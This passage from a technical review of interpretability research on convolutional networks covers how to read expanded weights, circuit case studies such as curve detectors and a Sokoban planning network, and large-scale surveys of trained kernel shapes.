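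| L | R | First detector | Second detector | Boundary neuron | Prediction from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This neuron responds strongly whenever one side has more fine texture than the other, but someone who read only the expanded weights would conclude that fine texture has no effect on it. *Visualizing Weights* shows the same thing in InceptionV1. A texture neuron two layers before the boundary detector strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed it, yet the expanded weight from the texture neuron to the boundary detector is almost zero.

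Several methods can recover the information lost in the sum. The simplest is to read the two steps separately, since the weights into the boundary neuron are clearly positive and so are the detectors' responses to their preferred textures. The Circuits researchers also suggest taking the gradient for a particular image with the ReLUs left in place. This gradient is +1 for L and −1 for R in the first row of the table, and the signs swap in the second. They also suggest finding the largest gradient that any input can produce, which here is +1 for either side, and factoring the gradients from many images to find the main cases. They left all of these methods for a later article.

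### What the components mix together

NMF also works poorly on the boundary neuron, because one-sided NMF groups input channels by the spatial layout of their weights, regardless of what the channels detect. Both kinds of high-low frequency detector connect to the boundary neuron through a similar vertical stripe of positive weights, so they end up in one component. That component represents two opposite textures and is as hard to label as a polysemantic neuron.

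A component also can't be traced back to the previous layer as if it were a neuron, because the network applies a ReLU to each channel separately before the component adds the channels together. In the simplified example, the inputs to the two detectors' ReLUs are L − R and R − L, which always sum to 0, but the sum after the ReLUs is 3 in the first row and 0 in the third. The component's value therefore can't be computed from the sum before the ReLUs, and the reader has to go back to the separate channels.

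When researchers factor neurons one at a time, each neuron also gets its own components. The red pattern for one neuron may combine quite different channels from the red pattern for its neighbour, so descriptions of neurons by their components can't simply be combined to describe the layer. *Visualizing Weights* recommends converting components back to neurons to describe the layer. Families such as the high-low frequency detectors are easier to describe because all their neurons can share one small set of components.

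### The long tail of small weights

Ranking connections by size doesn't settle how many to examine. For the high-low frequency detectors, the researchers show five channels for the fine-texture component, with amounts of 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55. For the smooth component, the amounts run from 0.44 to 0.34. Neither list has a gap that would justify stopping at five. Even for curve detectors, which the project studied most closely, Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Voss and colleagues suspect that the small weights could be an important part of the explanation because of polysemantic neurons.

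Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies the choice of connections in a circuit diagram and how well the simplified circuit reproduces the original neuron. They took 60 output channels from each of several networks trained on ImageNet, in layers from the third convolutional layer to the last. For each channel, they deleted kernels from all the layers that lead to it, at 13 levels that kept from 99% down to 0.1% of the kernels. They then compared the channel's responses to 2,000 images before and after the deletions.

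Choosing kernels by the average size of their weights preserved the responses less well than choosing them by scores based on gradients. One such score multiplies each weight by the rate at which the neuron's response changes with that weight, so a large kernel gets a low score if its output reaches the neuron only through a tiny kernel. This comparison is a harder test of size than ranking the direct inputs of one neuron, because the kernels come from many layers, but it still suggests that people who extend a diagram backwards over several layers should not pick connections by size alone.

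The importance of the small weights varied greatly between neurons. For one channel in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, 13 of the 12,864 kernels before it were enough to produce responses that correlated closely with the original ones. Other channels quickly lost their pattern of responses as kernels were removed. Correlation is also a lenient measure, since a circuit whose responses were all half as strong as the original's would still score perfectly.

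Some large weights may have no useful role, which makes the ranking even less reliable. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied layers that carry far more features than they have dimensions. The multiplied-out weights between the features then include interference weights, by-products of the crowding that do nothing for the network or make it slightly worse. In a toy network that packed 128 features into 16 dimensions, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. In a simpler version, comparing two networks trained from different random starts worked better, because only the useful weights agreed.

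A bottleneck in a convolutional network has the same form. In the example with channels A, B and C, everything that enters through J1 gets the pattern (1, 0, −1), whether or not that pattern is useful for each channel. Some of InceptionV1's expanded weights may therefore be interference too, though the direct measurements come from language models. In the tiny language model with the misleading "IN" connection, the Transformer Circuits Thread researchers found helpful and harmful connections at every size. Removing the 70% of connections that least affected the output barely worsened the model's predictions. Even so, by their rough count, the model had more helpful connections than the original network had weights.

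## Case studies of circuits inside trained convolutional networks

The Circuits researchers applied these methods to groups of neurons in InceptionV1 and published the results in 2020 and 2021. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that features, which are often single neurons, are the basic units of a network, that people can rigorously study the circuits that weights form between features, and that similar features and circuits appear in networks trained for different tasks. They called these claims speculative and compared them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

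The case studies mostly concern the claim about circuits. In each, researchers started with neurons they believed they could label, then checked whether the weights between them made sense.

### Curve detectors

Ten neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, such as an arch or a cup, and the ten orientations are spread around the full circle. The neurons get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues show the kernels as expanded weights because a bottleneck precedes the 5×5 convolution.

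When an early curve detector and a later one prefer the same orientation, the kernel between them has positive weights along the curve that the later neuron detects and zero or slightly negative weights around it. At each point along the curve, the early detector contributes evidence that a small piece of curve there runs in the right direction. If the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. If the two preferred orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are stronger at the end of the curve that fits the early detector better.

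A simple made-up rule reproduces all three patterns. Let θ be the orientation that the later neuron prefers and ψ the one that the early neuron prefers. At a point on the curve, let α be the angle by which the curve has turned since its middle. Set the weight there to cos(θ + α − ψ), and set all weights away from the curve to zero. For a curve that turns from −40° at one end to 40° at the other, with θ = 0, the weights are:

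| Early detector's preference (ψ) | One end (α = −40°) | Middle (α = 0°) | Other end (α = 40°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same orientation (0°) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Slightly different (30°) | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Opposite (180°) | −0.77 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

Under this rule, the weights along the curve depend only on the difference between θ and ψ. Rotating both neurons' preferred orientations by 90° rotates the kernel between them by 90°. Olah and colleagues found that the real weights also rotate with the orientation of the curve detector, and call circuits with this symmetry equivariant.

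Equivariance greatly reduces the number of kernels a person has to interpret. Ten early detectors and ten later ones would have 100 kernels between them, but only ten different relationships. This resembles the weight sharing in a convolution, except that designers build that sharing into the layer. Nothing in InceptionV1's design makes it share weights between orientations, so its approximate symmetry came from training.

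Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves, and they recommend the same arguments for testing other features.

1. **Feature visualization.** Optimising an image to excite one of the neurons reliably produces curves.
2. **Photographs.** The ImageNet pictures that excite a neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation. Pictures that excite it moderately tend to contain imperfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
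3. **Drawn curves.** The neurons respond as expected to artificial curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. They do not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. **Rotation.** When researchers rotate a picture that excites one neuron, its response fades and the detector for the next orientation takes over.
5. **Construction.** The weights leading into the neurons amount to a method for detecting curves. The researchers saw no sign of a second cause of firing, although they don't understand many of the smaller weights.
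6. **Use.** The later neurons that rely on curve detectors respond to things like circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and they use the curve detectors in the expected way.
7. **Rewriting.** The researchers set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, according to their understanding of the trained one, and its neurons behaved much like the originals.

The arguments from visualization, photographs, drawn curves and rotation concern what the neurons respond to, and neuroscientists use several of the same tests on animals. The arguments from construction, use and rewriting also test whether the weights are understandable.

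The researchers don't rule out that the neurons occasionally fire for something other than curves. For one of the ten neurons, a team member sorted over 800 images by hand. Strong responses reliably coincided with curves but were rare. When the researchers weighted each response by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves the labeller had missed. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could greatly change the response, which the tidy picture of the weights would not suggest.

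### Rewriting the curve detectors by hand

To check whether their explanation of InceptionV1's curve detectors left out anything essential, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors from scratch in *Curve Circuits*. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, following the algorithm the researchers believed they had found, without training the neurons or copying InceptionV1's weights. Neel Nanda describes the original circuit as having roughly 50,000 weights in *200 COP in MI*, his list of open problems.

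The curve-detection algorithm starts with Gabor filters. The following layers combine these into rough line detectors, then into better line detectors and small curve detectors, and finally into full curve detectors. At each step, a neuron has positive weights from simpler detectors along the line or curve it detects. Each kind of detector comes in rotated copies, so one rule describes the whole set.

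The researchers then compared the artificial neurons with the trained ones by showing drawn curves to both. The artificial neurons approximated the trained ones' responses across a range of radii and orientations, but were less robust to changes in colour and texture, which have little effect on the trained neurons. Drawn curves are a fairly easy test because they vary only in the ways the algorithm describes. In a photograph, a curve detector also has to handle shadows, fur and patterned backgrounds.

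A harder test is to put the artificial neurons into InceptionV1 and measure how well it classifies photographs. According to Nanda, the researchers did this and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He gives no figure, and he lists as an open problem how much of it hand-written curve detectors can recover. The result is also hard to judge without knowing how much worse the network does with no curve detectors, which are only ten of the 480 neurons in their layer. If removing them barely affects performance, even poor replacements would seem to work.

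Rewriting the curve detectors' weights by hand is still the strongest evidence in these case studies, because vague explanations can't be turned into working weights. It shows that a few simple rules are enough to detect curves. The trained network may do more than follow those rules, however, and some of its small, unexplained weights might make the trained neurons tolerate changes in colour and texture.

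### High-low frequency detectors

People expected curve detectors in image networks because neuroscientists had already found them in animals, but the researchers had not expected the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. These detectors are evidence that the Circuits approach also works for less intuitive features. They often respond where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. The images that most strongly activated one of them included a microphone's metal lattice and the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head.

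The weights mostly support the explanation that these detectors combine earlier neurons that respond to fine or smooth texture regardless of angle, with one kind on each side. The detectors' responses alone cannot rule out that they instead combine earlier neurons that already detect a change of texture at a particular angle. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the whole family receives input from the fine-texture and smooth-texture groups already described. The detectors differ in where their positive and negative weights are, which determines the orientation each one prefers.

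The researchers also ranked the neurons in the next layer by the size of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 help to detect boundaries, most often those of objects. Like neuron 345, they mostly ignore which side has the fine texture. A neuron that detects an object can also have negative weights where the object should continue without a break, so a change of texture there reduces the neuron's activation.

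So the same weights make sense both as a way of building the detectors and of using them. However, this account covers only the strongest connections of one family in one layer. The detectors also contribute to neurons that respond to bumps, curves and textures, but the researchers give much less detail about these.

### Dog heads that face left or right

Curve and texture detectors are in the early layers, where features are simple. To find out whether deeper circuits can also be interpreted, Olah and colleagues traced one across four layers of InceptionV1. The network has to distinguish more than a hundred dog breeds and has many neurons that detect parts of dogs.

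Some of these neurons respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right. The network has two mirrored pathways across three layers, one for each direction. Neurons in each pathway have negative weights to neurons in the other, which sharpens the difference between them. The pathways then meet in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

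The spatial layout of the weights fits this description. Two neurons respond to a head with a neck attached, and each has positive weights for the head only on the side where the head should be. Where the pathways meet, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up in the same place either way.

In a simplified version, the negative weights subtract, as in the boundary neuron described earlier. If l and r are the amounts of evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, the pathways compute ReLU(l − r) and ReLU(r − l), and the last neuron adds their outputs. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that fits both directions equally well therefore produces no response. A network without separate pathways would add l and r and respond most strongly to the jumble.

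The expanded weights through the two pathways cancel here too, so only the separate steps are readable. The simplified version of the circuit also leaves out more direct routes from dog parts to the final neurons.

The researchers also tested their account by removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks, which made InceptionV1 misclassify animals that faced right. This confirms that the network uses the neuron as its label suggests, but it is weak evidence about the weights, because removing any neuron that responds mainly to right-facing animals might have the same effect. A more direct test would be to delete only the negative weights between the pathways and check whether the jumble then excites the final neuron. Olah and colleagues said they planned to edit this circuit's weights in a later article.

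### A car detector that joins the dogs

The car detector mentioned earlier as an example of superposition is in a later layer, mixed4c. Its kernels have positive weights from window detectors at the top and from wheel detectors at the bottom. This circuit is as easy to read as the curve circuit, but the next layer spreads the car signal over the dog neurons.

The network in this example had already separated cars from dogs before combining them again, so a failure to separate them does not explain the polysemantic neurons. Such a failure might explain some other polysemantic neurons.

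The weights that follow are much harder to read, because each one might be there for dogs, for cars or for both.

Hamblin and colleagues found a partial solution in AlexNet that starts from the images instead. One neuron responded both to terriers and to metal cylinders. The researchers pruned the kernels leading to it twice, once to preserve its responses to terriers and once for cylinders, and obtained two distinguishable circuits. As a check, they mixed the images, split them at random and pruned for each half. These circuits were nearly the same, so the earlier difference came from the subject of the images.

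The same method worked on a neuron that seems to detect concentric circles. Corners also excite it a little, perhaps because the two sides of a corner line up with the ends of an arc. The neuron's responses to corners at different angles depended on separable groups of kernels, which fits the idea that networks assemble circles from detectors for pieces of curve. An automatic procedure chose the kernels, so the result depends less on the researchers' judgement than a hand-drawn circuit does, though they still chose the neurons and the images.

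### A network that plans moves in a puzzle

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a convolutional network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets inside a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards over two billion moves, without a built-in model of the game.

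The network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels and 3×3 kernels. Each layer's output feeds back into the network, which runs through all three layers three times before every move. Each channel's map has one position for each square of the board, so most of its activity can be compared directly with the board, although many channels are shifted by a square or two.

The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 75 of them. They call 59 of these "path channels". A path channel for pushing boxes to the right, for example, is active at the squares from which the network will later push a box to the right. Several channels can represent the same direction, some for the next ten or so moves and others for moves further ahead.

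With the channels labelled, the kernels turned out to carry out a search for a route:

The first two layers have no non-linear step between them, so the researchers merged them with the next layer's kernels into 9×9 kernels that apply directly to the picture of the board. As with the merged linear layers described earlier, the raw kernels mean little on their own. The merged kernels start a route by activating squares beside boxes and targets in the right path channels.

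Other kernels extend the path by spreading a path channel's activity one square in that channel's direction. Some work forwards from the box and some backwards from the target. Kernels between channels for different directions allow turns, but their weights are smaller, so the path tends to continue straight.

**Stopping and backing up.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels spread these values just as they spread positive ones, which erases dead-end routes.

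Channels for different directions have negative weights to each other at the same square, so a slightly stronger route suppresses the others and is selected. The dog-head pathways suppress each other in a similar way.

A single row of squares is enough to show how extension and backing up work. Suppose that the kernel (1, 1, 0) adds each square's left neighbour to its own value, and that the network limits all values to between −1 and 1. An active square at the left end then spreads to the right:

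(1, 0, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 1, 0)

Now suppose that the route hits a wall, which makes the last value −1. The backward kernel (0, 1, 1) adds each square's right neighbour, and the negative value moves back along the route:

(1, 1, 1, −1) → (1, 1, 0, −1) → (1, 1, −1, −1) → (1, 0, −1, −1)

The real kernels are less uniform than the clearest pictures, which are averages over many connections. The researchers say that in most individual kernels, the ideal pattern is shifted or has an extra square or two.

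They tested this account by changing the network in several ways:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the stored values of the 59 path channels | The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6% |
| Erase those of 37 randomly chosen path channels | It fell by 41.3% |
| Erase those of the 37 other channels | It fell by 10.5% |
| Edit the box and agent channels to favour a different move | The player made a different move as intended in 88.1% of cases |
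| Replace negative values at walls with positive ones | The route beside the wall survived in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones |
| Set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero | Two equally good routes both stayed active |
| Multiply the recurrent kernels by 1.2 | The network solved a zigzag puzzle on boards up to 25×25, up from 15×15 |

The experiments in the first five rows of the table changed activations but not weights, so they test the channel labels. Those in the other two rows test the account of the kernels. Setting kernels to zero had the predicted effect, but the researchers showed this on a puzzle made for the purpose.

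The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and on larger ones the activity in the path channels faded before the routes met. If the extension kernels were too weak to carry a route that far, strengthening them should help, and multiplying them by 1.2 did. Scaling up all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. Larger factors were unreliable, and at 1.4 the activity on one large board became chaotic. For the larger boards, the researchers also had to replace the final dense part of the network, which works only on the original board size, with a simpler readout.

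This network is a good subject for circuit analysis because each position in its feature maps matches a place that people can see, and moves always go in one of four directions. Networks trained on natural images have neither advantage beyond their early layers.

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 channels. They also don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the route. When they used the labels to predict the activity of the box channels, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.66 with the real values. They regard this as a lower bound because their method was so simple. They describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering, and as the most detailed account so far of a network of this complexity.

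### How much of a network the cases cover

One successful case shows that hidden convolutional weights can be readable, but concluding that they usually are requires knowing how the researchers chose the cases and how much of the network those cases cover.

The Circuits researchers chose curve detectors because curves are easy to draw, which makes it easy to test a neuron's response to them, and because the neurons are few enough layers from the pixels that researchers can follow every connection back. These are good reasons to start with curve detectors, but they also make curve detectors easier to study than most neurons. Even so, the researchers spent months on the family after expecting to understand it in a week, though they say a glance was enough to see the basics.

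Circuit analysis has explained only a small share of InceptionV1's weights. The network has about seven million, so a circuit with 50,000 is less than 1% of the total. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the Circuits work thoroughly labels the network's features but explains the weights in only a small part of it. The share is larger in the Sokoban network, where the researchers looked at every channel, but that network is much smaller and they did not explain every kernel.

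The parts of a network can't always be explained separately and then combined. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* isolates and compares the circuits that a network uses to recognise different categories. Pairs of circuits shared anywhere from less than 1% to more than 99% of their connections. The researchers suspect that the full network needs inhibition to manage interference between competing pathways. If so, a circuit studied on its own may be missing some of the weights that matter when many objects are in view.

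It is also unclear whether the ten curve neurons are the right units to describe. They leave gaps between their preferred orientations, and the features that Gorton found with sparse autoencoders fill most of these gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used a method that groups related directions into blocks and found that a single block covered every orientation. It concluded that the neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of one continuous representation of a curve's angle.

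The made-up cosine rule shows how the weights could be simpler in such a description. At a given point on the curve, suppose that the early detectors have activations x<sub>ψ</sub>. Their total contribution to the later neuron is

$$\sum_\psi x_\psi \cos(\theta+\alpha-\psi) = \cos(\theta+\alpha)\sum_\psi x_\psi\cos\psi \;+\; \sin(\theta+\alpha)\sum_\psi x_\psi\sin\psi .$$

The two sums on the right do not depend on which later neuron is being computed, so two numbers at each position hold everything the later layer needs from the early detectors, however many there are. Real curve neurons are more complicated, and the block contained further components that repeat more than once in a full turn. One of these explains why some curve neurons respond equally to curves 180° apart. If the kernels have a similar structure, a table of kernels between neurons describes the circuit correctly but at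 unnecessary length.

### Whether the same circuits form elsewhere

If similar circuits appear in many networks, studying one network helps researchers understand the others. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a 50-layer residual network. They also found some of the same low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence "anecdotal" because they had compared only a few features, and not systematically.

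They also wrote that, to show that two networks share a circuit, researchers would have to find matching features in several layers of each network and show that the weights between those features have the same structure. Similar responses are weaker evidence because two neurons can respond to the same pictures for different reasons, as a fur detector and a dog detector might.

The high-low frequency detectors come closest to meeting this standard. Similar neurons appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and the residual network, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. Their weights also reduce to the same pair of components in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the residual network. This is a comparison of weights, though it covers only a single step of the computation and a handful of networks.

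Curve detectors also seem to form without convolutions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) measured how features in a vision transformer respond to drawn curves at different angles, as the Circuits researchers had done with neurons, and identified curve detectors among them. A transformer has no 3×3 or 5×5 kernels between its hidden layers, so it must compute these features with different weights. Curve detectors may therefore be common to many kinds of network even if the readable arc of positive weights is not.

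Taufeeque and colleagues compared networks more systematically, but only within one design. They trained four more copies of the Sokoban network from different random starts and labelled the channels automatically. All four had path channels and extension kernels like those of the original, with 21 to 28 channels for moving boxes. Most also had clear negative weights between competing directions. The researchers warn that a different kind of network or a different game might lead to a different algorithm.

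## Surveys of trained kernels across layers and models

The circuit studies explain a small number of connections in detail. Other researchers have collected kernels from many trained networks and compared their shapes, without asking what the channels on either side represent. These surveys can test the prediction that trained kernels fall into regular spatial patterns, most clearly in depthwise layers.

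### A database of 1.46 billion kernels

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, extracted the 3×3 kernels from 647 trained networks, a total of 1,464,797,156 kernels from 21,436 layers. The networks performed 11 kinds of task, including classification, image generation and estimating depth from a photograph. They had trained on 71 datasets, which the researchers sorted into 16 categories such as natural scenes, medical scans and seismic images. More than half of the networks (355) were ImageNet classifiers.

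Nobody can look through a billion kernels, so the researchers used principal component analysis. A 3×3 kernel is a list of nine numbers. The analysis finds the pattern along which the kernels vary most, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on until there are nine. If X is a table with one kernel per row and X̄ is the average kernel, the calculation is

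$$X - \bar X = U\,\Sigma\,V^{T}, \qquad \hat a_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The rows of V<sup>T</sup> are the nine patterns. The diagonal entries σ<sub>i</sub> of Σ measure how much the kernels vary along each pattern, and â<sub>i</sub> is that pattern's share of the total variation. Every kernel is the average kernel plus some amount of each pattern. Any 3×3 grid of numbers can be written this way, so the interesting part is how the amounts are distributed.

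To compare two groups of networks, Gavrikov and Keuper divided each kernel by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape counted. For each pattern i, they drew a histogram of the amounts in each group, P<sub>i</sub> and Q<sub>i</sub>. They then measured the "drift" between the groups as

$$D = \sum_i \hat a_i\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, Q_i) + \mathrm{KL}(Q_i \,\|\, P_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

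The drift is zero if the histograms are identical and grows as they diverge.

Classifiers, object detectors and image generators had similar kernels, partly because networks for other tasks often contain a classifier. Discriminators, which are trained to tell generated images from real ones, were the clearest exception. Their kernels looked much like random starting values. The subject of the training images also made little difference. Networks trained on medical scans stood out, but many of their layers consisted largely of kernels close to zero. A layer's position in the network mattered more. The further apart two layers were, the more their kernels differed, and the last tenth of the layers differed most from the rest.

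These comparisons pool the kernels of many networks, and individual networks differ more from one another. Averaged over all pairs of networks, the divergence along the first pattern was 0.90. A histogram with bars of 50% and 50% and one with bars of 90% and 10% diverge by 0.88, using natural logarithms. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the differences to defective layers, but when they removed those layers, they found no clear link between the defects and the differences.

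Similar histograms also don't imply that the kernels are readable. Two untrained networks initialized from the same distribution would have nearly identical histograms, but their kernels would be noise.

### Sparse and repetitive layers

Two further measures describe a single layer. The first, sparsity, is the share of kernels in which every weight is close to zero. For a layer L with c<sub>in</sub> input channels and c<sub>out</sub> output channels,

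$$S(L) = \frac{\text{number of kernels in } L \text{ with all weights between } -\varepsilon \text{ and } \varepsilon}{c_{in}\,c_{out}} .$$

The second, entropy, shows how evenly the layer's kernels spread over the nine patterns:

$$H = -\sum_i \hat a_i \log_{10} \hat a_i .$$

If all the kernels in a layer are scaled copies of one pattern, the entropy H is 0. If they vary equally along all nine directions, H is log<sub>10</sub> 9, or about 0.95. A large set of random kernels gives roughly the same value. Raising 10 to the power H gives an effective number of patterns.

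The average entropy over all layers in the database was 0.69, or about 4.9 patterns. It fell from 0.75 (5.6 patterns) in the early layers to 0.5 (3.2 patterns) in the late ones. Trained kernels are therefore more regular than noise and become more regular with depth. This gives some support to the prediction of regular patterns, though entropy doesn't measure whether the patterns look like edges, spots or no recognizable shape.

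The regularity of deep layers may also be a defect. Gavrikov and Keuper call a layer degenerate if many of its kernels are close to zero, since those contribute almost nothing, or if its kernels are nearly copies of each other. On average, 12% of a layer's kernels were close to zero, but 56.5% of layers had almost none and 9.9% had more than half.

The researchers suspected that degeneration comes from having more kernels than a task needs. To test this, they trained a range of designs, each in several sizes, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where even the smallest versions did nearly as well as the largest. These oversized networks had many more near-zero kernels than the ImageNet classifiers, and the entropy of their deep layers came close to 0. The effect was stronger on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories and is the easier task.

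Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks showed the opposite. An adversarial attack changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training counters this by adding such images to the training data. The robust networks in the database had almost no near-zero kernels in their deeper layers, and their kernels had higher entropy at every depth. A companion study, *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), compared 71 robust networks with normally trained networks of the same designs. The robust networks again had more diverse kernels, with the largest differences in the first and deepest layers.

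A layer with an entropy near 0 is the easiest to summarise, since one picture and a list of scaling factors describe all its kernels. But such layers are typical of networks with wasted capacity, and networks that withstand attacks have kernels that are harder to summarise.

### Clusters among depthwise kernels

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) visually compared random samples of ordinary and depthwise kernels from all layers of several ImageNet networks. The kernels showed no visible structure in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which use ordinary convolutions. Dots, edges and crosses appeared at every depth in MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt V2, which use depthwise convolutions.

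This fits the prediction that depthwise layers should have the clearest shapes. At least in VGG, the freedom to recombine kernels through a pointwise layer doesn't explain why the ordinary kernels look messy, because VGG has a ReLU after every convolution. Another possible reason is that an ordinary layer has a separate kernel for every pair of input and output channels, so the spatial processing of a channel can be spread over several kernels. A depthwise kernel does all the spatial processing that its channel gets in that layer.

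Kernel size may also contribute, since patterns are easier to see in ConvNeXt's 7×7 kernels than in the 3×3 kernels of most ordinary layers. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also found dots and edges among MobileNetV3's 3×3 depthwise kernels.

To sort the kernels without deciding on the shapes in advance, the researchers used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. The procedure had four steps:

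1. They collected over a million kernels of each size, 5×5 and 7×7. They subtracted each kernel's mean and scaled it to length 1, so that kernels with the same pattern but different strengths became identical.
2. They trained the autoencoder to compress each kernel into a single number between 0 and 1 and rebuild the kernel from that number.
3. They fed 500 evenly spaced numbers into the rebuilding half. This gave a series of kernels that changed gradually from one shape to another, and they labelled the stretches with a clear shape by hand.
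4. They compared every real kernel with 10,000 rebuilt ones and assigned it to the closest, provided that the match was good enough. For 7×7 kernels, this meant a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the two kernels have nothing in common.

Ten shapes stood out. Most resemble a difference of Gaussians or its derivatives. A Gaussian is a smooth round bump, and subtracting a wide one from a narrow one,

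$$\mathrm{DoG}(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma_1^2} - e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \sigma_1 < \sigma_2,$$

leaves a positive centre with a weaker negative ring around it. (The formula leaves out the constants that set the relative heights of the two bumps.) Neuroscientists have long used this function to describe cells in the retina. Its first derivative is positive on one side and negative on the other, like an edge detector, and its second derivative is a stripe between two stripes of the opposite sign. The researchers also found crosses, for which they know no exact formula. Most shapes came in two versions with opposite signs.

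The share of kernels that matched a rebuilt kernel varied widely between networks:

| Network | Kernel size | Share of kernels matched |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 7×7 | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 7×7 | 82.1% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 7×7 | 95.2% |
| HorNet Tiny | 7×7 | 80.7% |
| HorNet Large | 7×7 | 68.6% |
| MogaNet Tiny | 7×7 | 80.8% |
| MogaNet XLarge | 7×7 | 55.3% |
| ConvMixer, 32 layers | 7×7 | 56.7% |
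| MobileNetV3 Large | 5×5 | 87.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5×5 | 73.1% |
| EfficientNet-ES, pruned | 5×5 | 49.8% |

A match can be loose, since at a cosine similarity of 0.7 the rebuilt shape accounts for only about half of the kernel's variation (0.7² = 0.49). Chance still can't explain the clusters. By a rough calculation, at most one in several thousand 7×7 kernels of pure noise would match any of the 10,000 rebuilt kernels this closely.

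Babaiee and colleagues write that more accurate models generally had more matching kernels, but this is doubtful within a single family of networks. ConvNeXt V2 Huge is more accurate than the Tiny version (86.3% against 83.0% on ImageNet), but a smaller share of its kernels matched. The share also fell with size in HorNet and MogaNet. Training on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories raised the share of matching kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Huge to 92.4%. A big network may therefore need more data before all its kernels take on a definite shape, which would be consistent with the wasted kernels in the oversized networks of the database.

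The mixture of shapes changes with depth. In ConvNeXt V2, differences of Gaussians dominate the early layers, while crosses become more frequent in later layers and make up almost all the common shapes in the last convolutional layer. Some layers are unusual. One layer of EfficientNet-B4 has many kernels with a solid square in one corner, and two copies trained from different random starts showed a similar trend. In HorNet Tiny, layer 14 has hardly any recognisable kernels, although the layers on either side are normal, and the researchers could not explain why.

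The shapes also depend on the training data. A ConvMixer network trained on only ten ImageNet categories, without the usual safeguards against memorising the images, had kernels with no clear patterns. Training the same design on CIFAR-10 gave the same result.

In another experiment, they initialized a ConvMixer network's kernels with differences of Gaussians and their derivatives. After 50 rounds of training on ImageNet, the network reached 69.0% accuracy, and 96% of its kernels matched a cluster. A copy that started from random values reached 66.4% accuracy. The initialized kernels seem to have changed little during training, so the experiment shows that these shapes are useful, but not that training would have found them.

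### Eight kernels in place of thousands

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues propose in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* that depthwise kernels converge to the same general set of shapes, whatever the layer, dataset or network design. The ConvMixer networks trained on few categories or small images are counterexamples if the hypothesis is meant to cover such data. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), the same group looked for the smallest such set and concluded that eight shapes are enough.

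They again trained an autoencoder that compresses each 7×7 kernel into one number, and sampled 50 evenly spaced shapes from it. They then replaced every depthwise kernel in a finished network with the closest version of one of these shapes. If f is a sampled shape with its mean removed and its length scaled to 1, and y is the learned kernel, the replacement is a·f + b, where

$$a = \sum_p f(p)\,y(p), \qquad b = \text{the mean of } y .$$

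For example, let the shape be (−1, 0, 1)/√2 and the learned kernel (1, 2, 6). Then a = 5/√2, b = 3, and the replacement is (0.5, 3, 5.5). Since a can be negative, a dot with a dark centre counts as the same shape as a dot with a bright centre.

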